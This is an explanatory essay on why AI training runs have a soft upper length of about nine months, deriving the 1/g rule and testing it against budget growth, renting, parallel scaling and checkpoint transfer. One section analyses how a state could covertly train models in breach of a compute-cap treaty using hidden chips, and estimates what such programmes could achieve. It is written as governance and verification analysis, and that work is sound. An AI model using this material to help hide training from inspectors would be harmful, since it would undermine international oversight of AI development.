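# The longest worthwhile AI training run

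## What sets the size of a training run

A training run is one continuous process that produces an AI model's final weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in a neural network that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them, and they start as random values. The developer feeds the network text or other data in small portions, and after each portion a program measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this for trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

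Chips and training methods both keep improving, so a developer who wants the best possible model by a given date has to decide when to begin. Starting six months from now, rather than today, leaves less time to train but allows the use of better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this trade-off puts a soft upper limit on how long a run is worth making. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the analysis, has since put the limit at about nine months if chips and methods keep improving at their recent pace. If progress stopped, waiting would gain nothing and the limit would disappear. It is a separate question how firmly the limit holds for ordinary developers, and whether it holds at all for a state that trains in secret, cannot freely buy new chips and risks discovery.

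### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the amount of arithmetic in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.) Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

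Four quantities multiply together to give the total:

C = N × H × U × L

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, U the utilisation (the share of that peak speed that training achieves) and L the run length in seconds. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula to companies that must work out whether their models fall under the stricter rules of the EU's AI Act. Its guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away, but exclude failed experiments and purely diagnostic tests. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way.

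C can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Processing one token takes about six operations per active parameter, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections, so C is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared this shortcut with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B and found that they differed by only about 6 per cent. The study still recommends the chip-based formula to regulators, because that formula works for any training technique and does not oblige companies to disclose a model's design. Only the chip-based formula is useful for questions about run length, because the parameter formula has no term for time.

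Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 312 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 chip, 989 for its successor the H100, and 2,250 for the newer B200, all with numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at some risk to the stability of training, so a speed means little without its number format.

Most large owners of chips have several kinds. To add them up, analysts convert everything to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. At the 16-bit speeds above, a B200 counts as about 2.3 and an A100 as about 0.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* uses this unit to compare the largest developers' fleets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, also uses it in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025),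 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The unit ignores a chip's memory, which also affects training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but judge that raw speed matters more.

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. A chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until earlier ones have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adds that memory has not sped up as fast as processing, which makes large models, spread over many chips, especially hard to run efficiently. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large distributed runs, which is a reasonable default, but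 newer chips can fall below it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21 per cent in steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips, and an average of 18 per cent after allowing for slow restarts.

One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴, operations per second. Over a year, which is about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, that comes to 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation the same chip would perform half as many operations, and at 60 per cent 1.5 times as many.

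Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size performs about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take a little over two months. With a tenth of the chips, it would take just under two years. By this arithmetic, a developer with a small cluster could match one with a large cluster by training for a decade. The reason not to do so is that chips and training methods improve in the meantime.

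### Effective compute

A model can be much more capable than one trained several years earlier with the same FLOP total. Developers keep finding better network designs, data and training recipes, which let a new model match an old one with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups all these savings as algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for them by multiplying the FLOP total by the efficiency of the training method, relative to the methods of a chosen starting year.

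If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with next year's methods will have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by this year's standard. It should produce about as good a model as a run three times its size would today. Progress is uneven, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, by itself cut the arithmetic needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is close to two years of ordinary progress. Treating a better method as a fixed multiplier is also a simplification, because it assumes that small and large runs benefit equally.

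Hardware progress lowers the price of each operation, so the same budget buys more chips or faster ones. Better methods get more result from each operation, so the two effects multiply. Epoch AI's central estimates are a factor of 1.35 a year for chips and 3 a year for methods. On those figures, a developer who waits a year to spend a fixed sum gets 1.35 × 3, or about 4, times as much effective compute from each day of training. A developer who commits to chips and methods early gives up that gain.

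### From "3x a year" to a growth rate

Researchers report progress as a factor per year, a doubling time, or a total gain over several years. Calculating run length requires converting these to a single form, the continuous growth rate g. A quantity that grows at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. If a quantity triples every year, then e^g = 3, so g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

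| Progress as reported | Calculation | Growth rate g (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | ln 3 | 1.10 |
| 1.35x a year | ln 1.35 | 0.30 |
| doubling every 2.46 years | ln 2 ÷ 2.46 | 0.28 |
| 44x in 7 years | ln 44 ÷ 7 | 0.54 |
| computation needed halves every 8 months | ln 2 ÷ (8/12) | 1.04 |

A rate of 1.10 a year triples a quantity in twelve months, an increase of 200 per cent rather than 110, because growth compounds continuously. Over six months it gives a factor of e^0.55, or 1.73, which is the square root of 3 because two such half-years make one tripling.

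The third and fourth rows are the figures Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022 for chips and methods, respectively. The last row comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that compares three estimates of algorithmic progress. One is a halving time of eight months, and the others are factors of about 4 and about 3 a year. Converted to continuous growth rates, the three are fairly close, at 1.04, 1.39 and 1.10 a year.

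Continuous rates are also convenient because when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If chips improve at a rate of 0.30 and methods at 1.10, effective compute per dollar grows at 1.40. This gives a factor of e^1.40, or about 4, the same as before.

### Capping training by FLOP

Governments that wanted to restrain AI development would have few inputs they could control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. Computation is also easy to quantify, so an agreement between states could forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which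 inspectors would enforce largely by tracking chips. If every large cluster is monitored and the unmonitored ones are small, a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would take impractically long. The cap weakens with time because algorithmic progress raises the effective compute that a state can reach while staying under it, so their draft treaty also restricts research into better methods.

The obvious danger to such an agreement is a covert programme, in which a state that has joined the agreement secretly trains models in breach of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on training, borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to keep them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state that already has the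 chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 at separate sites and train one model across them. It therefore recommends that inspectors track the chips from the factory onwards and not rely on finding data centres.

Now suppose that the inspectors' count comes up 5,000 H100-equivalents short. To estimate what the missing chips could train, an analyst needs all four terms of the formula. The audit gives the number of chips in H100-equivalents, which also fixes the speed per chip. Utilisation is uncertain, but within the range that Erben and colleagues give, it changes the estimate by at most a factor of three. The run length can't be measured, so the analyst has to assume one, and the estimate grows in proportion to it. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, 6.2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁶ in two years.

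The same assumption is needed for the reverse calculation, from a forbidden model to the number of chips a cheat would need to train it. Shavit calculated that a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 314 H100s, cautiously assuming that every chip works at its full peak speed. That figure is for a one-year run, and a two-year run would take at least 157.

A state could in principle run its chips for ten years and accumulate twenty times the FLOP of a six-month run. If runs beyond a certain length are not worthwhile, an analyst can use that length to set an upper limit on the estimated FLOP. However, the nine-month figure applies to developers who can wait for better chips and then buy them. A covert programme may have only the chips it managed to hide.

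## Why starting later can produce a better model

Astronomers argued in the 1990s that it can be better to start a long computer calculation later, and a similar argument concerns the best time to launch a starship. Both arguments lead to the formula that Epoch AI later applied to training runs.

### Slow computers and slow starships

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer and begin a long calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

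Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. An astronomer who waits s months can buy a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, and so finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Setting the derivative to zero gives the waiting time that brings the earliest finish:

s = t_c × ln(N / t_c), where t_c = 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months

If a calculation would take 41.2 months today, the astronomer should wait a year before starting. The new machine will be about 1.6 times as fast and will need 26 months, so the work will end 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. If the calculation would take less than 26 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so the astronomer should start at once.

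If computing power doubles every 18 months, a calculation started after the best wait takes 26 months, whatever its size. A job ten times as large needs 60 more months of waiting, but the run takes no longer. Computing power grows by a factor of e in those 26 months, so the length of the run is 1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of 0.46 a year.

Other scientists repeated the rule as serious advice. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars, cites it as a reason not to attempt any computation that would take longer than 26 months with present technology. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same calculation under the heading "When not to compute", but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

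*Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) applied the idea to spacecraft. If ships keep getting faster, a later ship may overtake one that leaves today. Every generation can expect this, so a civilisation might put off leaving indefinitely. Kennedy called this an incentive trap and resolved it by showing that one departure time minimises the sum of waiting time and travel time. A ship that leaves then arrives before ships that leave earlier or later.

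His example was Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe, the journey would take 12,000 years. In a passage that the blog Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy supposes that the attainable speed doubles every 100 years. A crew that waits 690 years can then make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. But 690 years is too long to wait. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's best departure, which is after about 635 years, with a journey of 145. That crew arrives after 780 years, ten years ahead of the crew that held out for a faster ship. The 145 years are again 1/g, since 100 / ln 2 is 144. (Kennedy gives the growth rate as 1.4 per cent a year. His numbers fit only if speed grows about half as fast as that, which is a doubling every century.)

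Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used Kennedy's formula with a faster growth rate. He found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, nobody should wait if the destination is already within about 22 years' travel (15 / ln 2 is 21.6), whereas Kennedy's slower rate gave 145 years. The best length of a training run depends just as heavily on the measured rate of progress.

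All these calculations rest on the assumption that progress continues whether or not anyone waits. That is reasonable for one astronomer or one AI developer, but not for everyone at once. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if all customers waited for better computers, the sales that pay for developing them would collapse.

### Deriving the best run length

Gottbrath and Kennedy looked for the earliest date by which a given task could be finished. Sevilla and colleagues instead fixed the end date, T, and looked for the largest training run that a developer with a set budget could complete by then. The developer chooses only the start date, S, spends the whole budget that day on the best chips available, and trains on them until T.

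Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a constant rate g:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

(H now stands for speed per dollar, where the earlier formula for compute used it for speed per chip.) The compute that each dollar yields by the end date is this speed multiplied by the length of the run:

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best balance, differentiate with respect to S. The derivative of H(S) is g × H(S), and the derivative of T − S is −1, so the product rule gives

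dF/dS = g × H(S) × (T − S) − H(S) = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

H(S) is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. If the planned run is longer than 1/g, the bracket is positive and a later start yields more compute. If the run is shorter than 1/g, a later start yields less. The maximum is where the bracket equals zero:

L = T − S = 1/g

For chips alone, the 2022 analysis used a growth rate of 0.281 a year, so starting a month later makes the chips about 2.3 per cent faster. The delay shortens a ten-year run by only 0.8 per cent, so the run does more computation in total. A one-year run does less, because it loses 8.3 per cent of its training time. The gain in speed equals the loss of time for a run of about 3.6 years, which is 1/0.281.

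The length of the longest worthwhile run does not depend on the budget, the end date or the initial quality of chips. A developer with a million dollars should train for as long as one with a billion, provided both pay the same price for computing power.

Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a budget of a billion dollars, a deadline at the start of 2030, and chips that delivered 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2022. If every chip runs at full speed, a training run that starts at the beginning of 2022 performs 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the deadline. A run that starts in the middle of 2026 performs 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its chips are about 3.5 times as fast per dollar. A run that starts at the beginning of 2029 uses chips seven times as fast per dollar as those of 2022, but it lasts only one year and performs 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

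Progress in training methods makes the best run length much shorter. The developer now maximises effective compute, so F(S) gains another factor, the efficiency of the best method known on the start date. The developer is assumed to keep that method until the end of the run. The two growth rates add, so g becomes 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822 a year, and the best run length falls from 3.6 years to 1.2. With Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of the same two trends, g is 1.40 a year and the best run length is 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Growing budgets and upgrades during the run also change the result.

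In *37*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) compared the situation to a reverse interest rate, because money is more useful later than now. His guest, Sevilla, replied that a ten-year training run would be completely outclassed by one that began in the last year. He recalled that in the sequencing of human DNA, a project with newer technology beat one that had started much earlier. The two projects actually finished their first drafts at about the same time, but the private one had started in 1998, eight years after the public Human Genome Project.

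### The cost of running too long

A training run that continues past 1/g keeps improving its model, but the model ends up worse than the one the same money could have produced by the same date with a later start.

To measure the loss, write the speed per dollar at the start of the run as H(T) × e^(−gL), which is the speed at the end date discounted for L years of missed progress. The run then yields H(T) × L × e^(−gL). The best run, with L = 1/g, yields H(T) / (g × e). Dividing the first by the second gives

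share of the best run = x × e^(1−x), where x = gL

Here x is the run length as a multiple of the best run length. The table is an original calculation from this formula and Epoch AI's 2025 growth rates, which give a best run length of 8.58 months. The last column converts the loss into time by showing how much earlier a developer with the same budget could have had an equally good model by training for the best length.

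| Run length | x | Effective compute, as a share of the best run | Delay compared with a run of the best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.35 | 67% | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 94% | 0.5 months |
| 8.6 months | 1.00 | 100% | none |
| 12 months | 1.40 | 94% | 0.5 months |
| 18 months | 2.10 | 70% | 3.1 months |
| 24 months | 2.80 | 46% | 6.6 months |
| 36 months | 4.20 | 17% | 15 months |
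| 48 months | 5.59 | 6% | 25 months |

Effective compute changes little near the best run length. A run that is 10 per cent too long or too short loses about half a per cent of its effective compute, and any run between six months and a year long loses at most 6 per cent. A developer with a practical reason to train for a year therefore loses little by doing so. Beyond a year, the exponential term dominates. A two-year run achieves less than half of the maximum effective compute, a three-year run about a sixth, and Sevilla's ten-year run about one part in 30,000.

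These shares depend on the growth rates, which are uncertain. If the best run length is 14.2 months, the top of Epoch AI's range, a two-year run achieves 85 per cent of the maximum. If it is 6.1 months, the same run achieves 21 per cent. A three-year run falls well short of the maximum anywhere in the range, achieving between 4 and 55 per cent.

### Why assume a fixed end date?

Few developers have a fixed release date. If a model is still improving, its developer can keep training it and release it later, but the derivation does not account for this.

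Sevilla and colleagues answer that competition has the same effect as a deadline. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and several finish in any given quarter. Among those, the laboratory that started nearest the best time will have the largest run. Suppose three laboratories with equal budgets finish on the same day, after 24, 9 and 3 months of training. By the table, the 9-month run has about twice the effective compute of the 24-month run and one and a half times that of the 3-month run. The leading models should therefore come from runs of roughly the best length, even if no laboratory has calculated it. Kennedy drew the same conclusion about rival groups of settlers in a comment on Centauri Dreams, writing that a group that leaves at the wrong time arrives last.

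This comparison assumes that laboratories have equal budgets. A laboratory with 2.2 times its rivals' money could train for two years and still match their best model. When one developer far outspends the others, the largest run may be that developer's, whatever its length. The developer would still have had a better model by starting later, even if no competitor produced one.

A developer can also aim to reach a given level of capability as soon as possible, with no fixed end date. This is Gottbrath's problem with faster progress. If a model would need 24 months of training with today's chips and methods, and the growth rate is 1.40, the developer should wait 8.8 months and then train for 8.6. The model is ready after 17.4 months, 6.6 months sooner than with an immediate start. If the model needs less than 8.6 months of training today, the developer should begin now. In both cases, the run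 should last no longer than 1/g, which is 8.6 months here.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique from a 2023 mentorship programme in which Epoch researchers took part, objects that developers do not choose run lengths in this way, but trade off model quality, cost and an early release. The critique still accepts that the calculated length, 1/g, can give an upper bound, because a developer who cares more about an early release will train for less time. Epoch largely agrees in a later comment posted under the critique. It says developers weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, and it expects a ceiling of about a year to hold while chips and methods improve at recent rates. On this reading, 1/g is a poor guide to how long a particular developer will choose to train.

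### Models trained for years in secret

When the 2022 analysis appeared, a reader asked why Epoch had published something that might help developers time their runs better. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, thought it was unlikely to help them, since large runs were probably already close to the best length. He also saw a benefit for people worried about AI risk, because the result suggests that the world will not be surprised by highly capable models trained in secret for years. According to the table, a three-year run gets 17 per cent of the effective compute that the same money could buy with a later start. By the time a secret run of that length finished, developers working in the open should have something better.

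That conclusion depends on the secret developer not having much more money than open developers. With about six times the budget of the leading open developer, a three-year run would match the best open model. The conclusion also depends on open developers being free to train the largest models they can. If an international agreement caps training runs, a secret model has to beat only the models allowed under the cap, and even a badly timed run can do that. Training for two years on 5,000 hidden H100s would use 125 times the compute allowed under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

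The advantage of starting later also depends on continued progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) applies Epoch's formula to a developer evading such rules and finds a limit of about 4.5 months, using today's unregulated growth rates for chips, methods and spending. According to the paper, an agreement might slow progress in chips and methods but probably could not stop it. Any slowdown would lengthen the best run in proportion, so an agreement that slowed research would make long secret runs more worthwhile. If g fell from 1.40 to 0.70, the best run length would rise from 8.6 months to 17, and at a quarter of the present rate it would be almost three years.

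Besiroglu's inference, like the nine-month limit, assumes a developer who can wait and buy better chips. It also applies only to single runs that last years. Its length would not put a secret nine-month run at a disadvantage, and a programme could do several in a row, each using the best methods available when it started.

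## How the limit changes when the assumptions change

The 8.6-month limit applies to a developer who spends a fixed sum on chips in a single day, keeps those chips and one training method until the deadline, and gets nothing for the chips afterwards. Few real developers behave like this. Other assumptions give limits from about five months to more than three years, and under some the formula gives no useful answer.

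### Budgets that grow

A developer who waits may have more money to spend as well as better chips to buy. Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Hardware progress (g_H) accounted for 0.28 of this, and they attributed the other 1.03 to budget growth (g_I). If the developer buys all its chips on the start date, both rates are reasons to wait, and they add:

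L = 1 / (g_H + g_I) = 1 / 1.31 = 0.76 years, or 9.1 months

Algorithmic progress (g_S) adds another 0.54, which brings the total to 1.85 and the best run length down to 6.5 months.

### Adding chips during the run

Both of these results assume that money arriving after the start date is useless to the run. In practice a developer can pause, save the model and resume on a larger cluster. This makes no difference if the budget is fixed, because there is one date on which a dollar buys the most computation before the deadline, and the developer should spend everything then. If the budget is growing, the developer should spend all it has on the start date and each later sum as soon as it arrives. The total compute is then

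F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

Here I(t) is the money available by time t and I′(u) is the rate at which new money comes in. The first term is the work of the chips bought at the start. The integral is the work of the chips added later, each of which has less time left to run. Differentiating gives

dF/dS = H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I)L − 1 − g_I L] = H(S) × I(S) × [g_H L − 1]

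If developers can add chips to a run as their budget grows, budget growth no longer affects the best run length, which returns to 1/g_H, or 3.6 years. Waiting for a larger budget has no advantage, because developers can spend the new money on a run that has already started. Epoch AI left budget growth out of its 2025 estimate for this reason, judging that developers can add new chips mid-run with some engineering effort. It kept hardware progress, because money spent on chips today can't buy better ones later.

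The cancellation is incomplete when methods are improving and the developer has to keep the one it began with. Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out this case, and Epoch added it to the 2022 article in May 2026. Multiplying F(S) by the efficiency of the method on the start date and setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H L + (g_S g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

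No algebraic solution for L exists, but trial and error finds one quickly. With the 2022 rates the equation becomes

0.397 L + 0.324 × (e^(1.311 L) − 1) = 1

The left side is 0.84 when L is 0.75 years and 1.28 when L is one year. It reaches 1 at L = 0.849 years, or 10.2 months.

With a fixed budget, the same rates for chips and methods gave 14.6 months. Budget growth therefore still shortens the best run, even though the developer can add chips, because much of the money arrives late and the developer has to spend it on the method the run started with. Budget growth also shortens the 2025 estimate. If budgets still grow at the 2022 rate, the equation gives 6.6 months, while Epoch's simpler formula, which leaves out budget growth, gives 8.6. Leaving it out is fully justified only if the developer can update the method as well as the chips during the run.

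Suppose that it can, and that each new method takes effect at once and at no cost. Work done at time u then counts at that day's efficiency, and the best run length is

L = ln(1 + g_S / g_H) / g_S

This comes to 17 months at the 2025 rates. A limit remains because the developer still has to commit money to chips. The table lists all the cases. The last two rows and the 2025 column, except for the 8.6-month figure, are original calculations that keep budget growth at 1.03.

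| Budget | Chips | Training method | Best run length | 2022 rates | 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Bought at the start | No progress | 1/g_H | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Fixed | Bought at the start | Fixed at the start | 1/(g_H + g_S) | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Growing | Bought at the start | No progress | 1/(g_H + g_I) | 9.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Growing | Bought at the start | Fixed at the start | 1/(g_H + g_I + g_S) | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
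| Growing | Added during the run | No progress | 1/g_H | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Growing | Added during the run | Fixed at the start | DeLorenzo's equation | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Fixed | Bought at the start | Updated during the run | ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S | 24 months | 17 months |
| Growing | Added during the run | Updated during the run | ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S | 24 months | 17 months |

Some published versions of these figures are wrong. Copies of the 2022 article on discussion forums still list 2.5 months for the case that should be 6.5 months, because the original calculation used 3.84 for budget growth instead of 1.03. Epoch corrected its own table in June 2023, but the surrounding text still contains "less than 3 months" and a range that starts at 2.5 months. It also lists 1.2 years as the shortest limit for a developer who can add chips, although the shortest is now 10.2 months.

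### Renting and resale

A developer that rents its chips by the hour pays the same for 10,000 chips over 8.6 months as for 86,000 chips over one month, because both runs use 63 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, the rental price that the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumes for its Nvidia H800s in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), either run costs about $126 million. The one-month run can start 7.6 months later, by which time, at Epoch's central rate, methods are twice as efficient.

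A renter should therefore wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a large number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their formula does not apply to a renter who needs only a small part of the capacity on the market. They did not study renting in depth because they were interested in the largest models, and some of the laboratories that train those own their chips. Renting this way would also be difficult for a very large run, since there may not be enough chips for hire at any price.

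Owners are closer to renters than the derivation implies. It charges the whole price of the chips to one training run, but when the run ends the owner can use them for another model, rent them out or sell them. Suppose that a used chip loses value only because newer ones are better, so that its price falls at the rate g_H. Six months of use then costs the owner 14 per cent of the purchase price. For a given net cost, the computation the owner can get by the deadline is proportional to

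L / (e^(g_H L) − 1)

This expression is largest when L is close to zero, so an owner who can raise the money to buy the chips and recover most of it later should also prefer a short run on many chips. The calculated limit then predicts run length poorly, but it is still an upper bound, because renting and resale only add reasons to start later.

### Limits on parallel training

A short run on many chips is worthwhile only if the extra chips speed up training. Berner, Brockman and colleagues measured this in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. With eight times as many machines processing eight times as much data at each step, the system reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about 3.2 times as much computation to get there. The researchers measured this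 early in training and suspected that the speed-up would be larger later on.

In a rough calculation where training speed grows as the number of chips raised to a power a, the OpenAI Five result implies that a is 0.44. Hardware progress that comes as more chips is then worth less than half as much, and the best run length for a buyer becomes 1 / (g_S + a × g_H). At the 2025 rates that is 9.7 months, only a month longer than before, because most of the benefit of waiting comes from better methods.

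For a renter the effect is larger. The best run length is no longer zero but

L = (1 − a) / (g_S + a × g_H)

which is about five and a half months if a is 0.44 and less than one month if a is 0.9. How short a rented run should be thus depends mostly on how well training spreads over more chips.

Hardware failures are another drawback of running on very many GPUs at once. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a single H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, so a cluster of 16,384 has a failure every three hours and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes. Each failure loses the time since the model was last saved, plus the time to recover. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that restarting from a saved copy, the usual remedy, causes long stoppages and slows training.

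Sevilla and colleagues list failures among the reasons to prefer shorter runs. They cite Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could not train for more than a day or two without an interruption. But the number of failures depends on total chip-hours, so a shorter run that uses more chips to reach the same total has just as many. If each failure stops the whole cluster, the shorter run loses more chip-hours because each failure idles more chips.

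### Uncertain progress and sudden jumps

The formula assumes that progress is smooth and predictable. Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty about progress to shorten runs, by analogy with investors who avoid tying up money when they can't foresee returns. They did not model this, and the analogy suits a developer who can watch the market and start when good chips appear. A cautious developer with a firm deadline might instead start early and train for longer, because it already knows what today's chips can do.

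Misjudging the average rate of progress reduces effective compute only slightly. According to the formula for runs of the wrong length, a developer who trains for 8.6 months still gets 90 per cent of the maximum effective compute if the best length is actually 14.2 months, and 94 per cent if it is 6.1 months.

Chips improve in jumps, with a new generation every year or two. A developer planning a run of a few months often has no new chip to wait for, so the only benefit of waiting is better methods. Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI in a later update, expect that accounting for these jumps would change their results by a few months at most.

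Suppose that methods improve smoothly at 3x a year, while chips improve by a factor of 1.82 all at once every two years. If no new chip is due before the deadline, the best run length is 1/g_S, or 10.9 months. If one is due, the developer should wait for it if it arrives at least 2.9 months before the deadline. The best run length can therefore be anywhere from 2.9 to 10.9 months, depending on the release date. This range is wider than Epoch suggests, but most of it is below the 8.6-month estimate that assumes smooth chip progress, and the maximum is only a little over two months above that estimate.

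### Moving a half-trained model

If a developer can move a half-trained model to new chips and new methods, no run has to become obsolete. Readers raised this objection as soon as the 2022 analysis appeared. Developers already save checkpoints (copies of the weights and the training program's internal state) in case a machine fails, and they can resume from one on different hardware. *Hardware Agnostic Training*, part of the manual for the open-source training library Levanter, describes a run that stopped on two GPUs and continued on Google's TPU chips. The model's error kept falling smoothly from where it had left off.

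The writer Gwern Branwen replied that moving a model to new chips always has drawbacks. A new generation of chips improves some capabilities more than others. Memory may double while communication between chips improves less, and low-precision arithmetic speeds up more than high-precision arithmetic. Each change alters the best shape for the network and the best amount of data to process at each step, so a model designed for the old chips will use the new ones less efficiently than one designed for them. Some faults may also be impossible to remove later. Gwern recalled image-generating models that broke down during training, then broke down again even after researchers resumed from a point thousands of steps earlier.

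His main example was OpenAI Five, which Berner and colleagues trained from June 2018 to April 2019 while the game, their code and the network itself kept changing. Restarting after every change would have been too expensive, so they developed a technique they called surgery. They altered the network's size or inputs so that the new version initially played as well as the old one, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times. The system used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (6.7 × 10²² FLOP) and beat the world champions.

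OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth as much, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the researchers stopped it, whereas the original had levelled off at a lower level of skill. (The paper gives Rerun's duration as two months, although the dates it prints are less than four weeks apart.)

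Rerun is good evidence that a much-altered model can end up worse than a fresh one. It is weaker evidence of how much extra compute each change required, because the original's 770 petaflop/s-days also included experiments, wrong turns and training on an unfinished version of the task. OpenAI could not have run Rerun first, since it found the settings during the ten months of surgery. Berner and colleagues estimated that retraining from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery also let them adopt a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

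Gwern thought a developer could go on upgrading one model indefinitely instead of restarting if future progress came mainly from better data and chips stayed much as they were. A saving of a third from better settings would not justify restarting, but a fundamentally different network design might. A developer that does restart will also adopt all the smaller improvements it had put off.

Whether to restart depends on how much of the new method the old model can absorb. Suppose that a run has lasted t months when a method m times as efficient appears, and that the existing model can get only a factor k out of it. With R months left and the same computing speed either way, continuing yields t + kR and restarting yields mR, both measured in months of training with the old method. Restarting is better if

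R > t / (m − k)

Suppose a threefold improvement appears six months into a run. If the old model can't use the improvement (k = 1), the developer should restart when more than three months remain. If the old model can get a factor of 2 from it, the developer should restart only when more than six months remain. If it can get the full factor of 3, restarting is never worthwhile.

### What developers have found since 2025

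Developers of recent models have reused old training on a large scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI took Kimi K2, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Each stage took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. The coding model Composer 2 then started from Kimi K2.5. Its developers trained it further on mostly code, using Nvidia's B300 chips and an 8-bit number format (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

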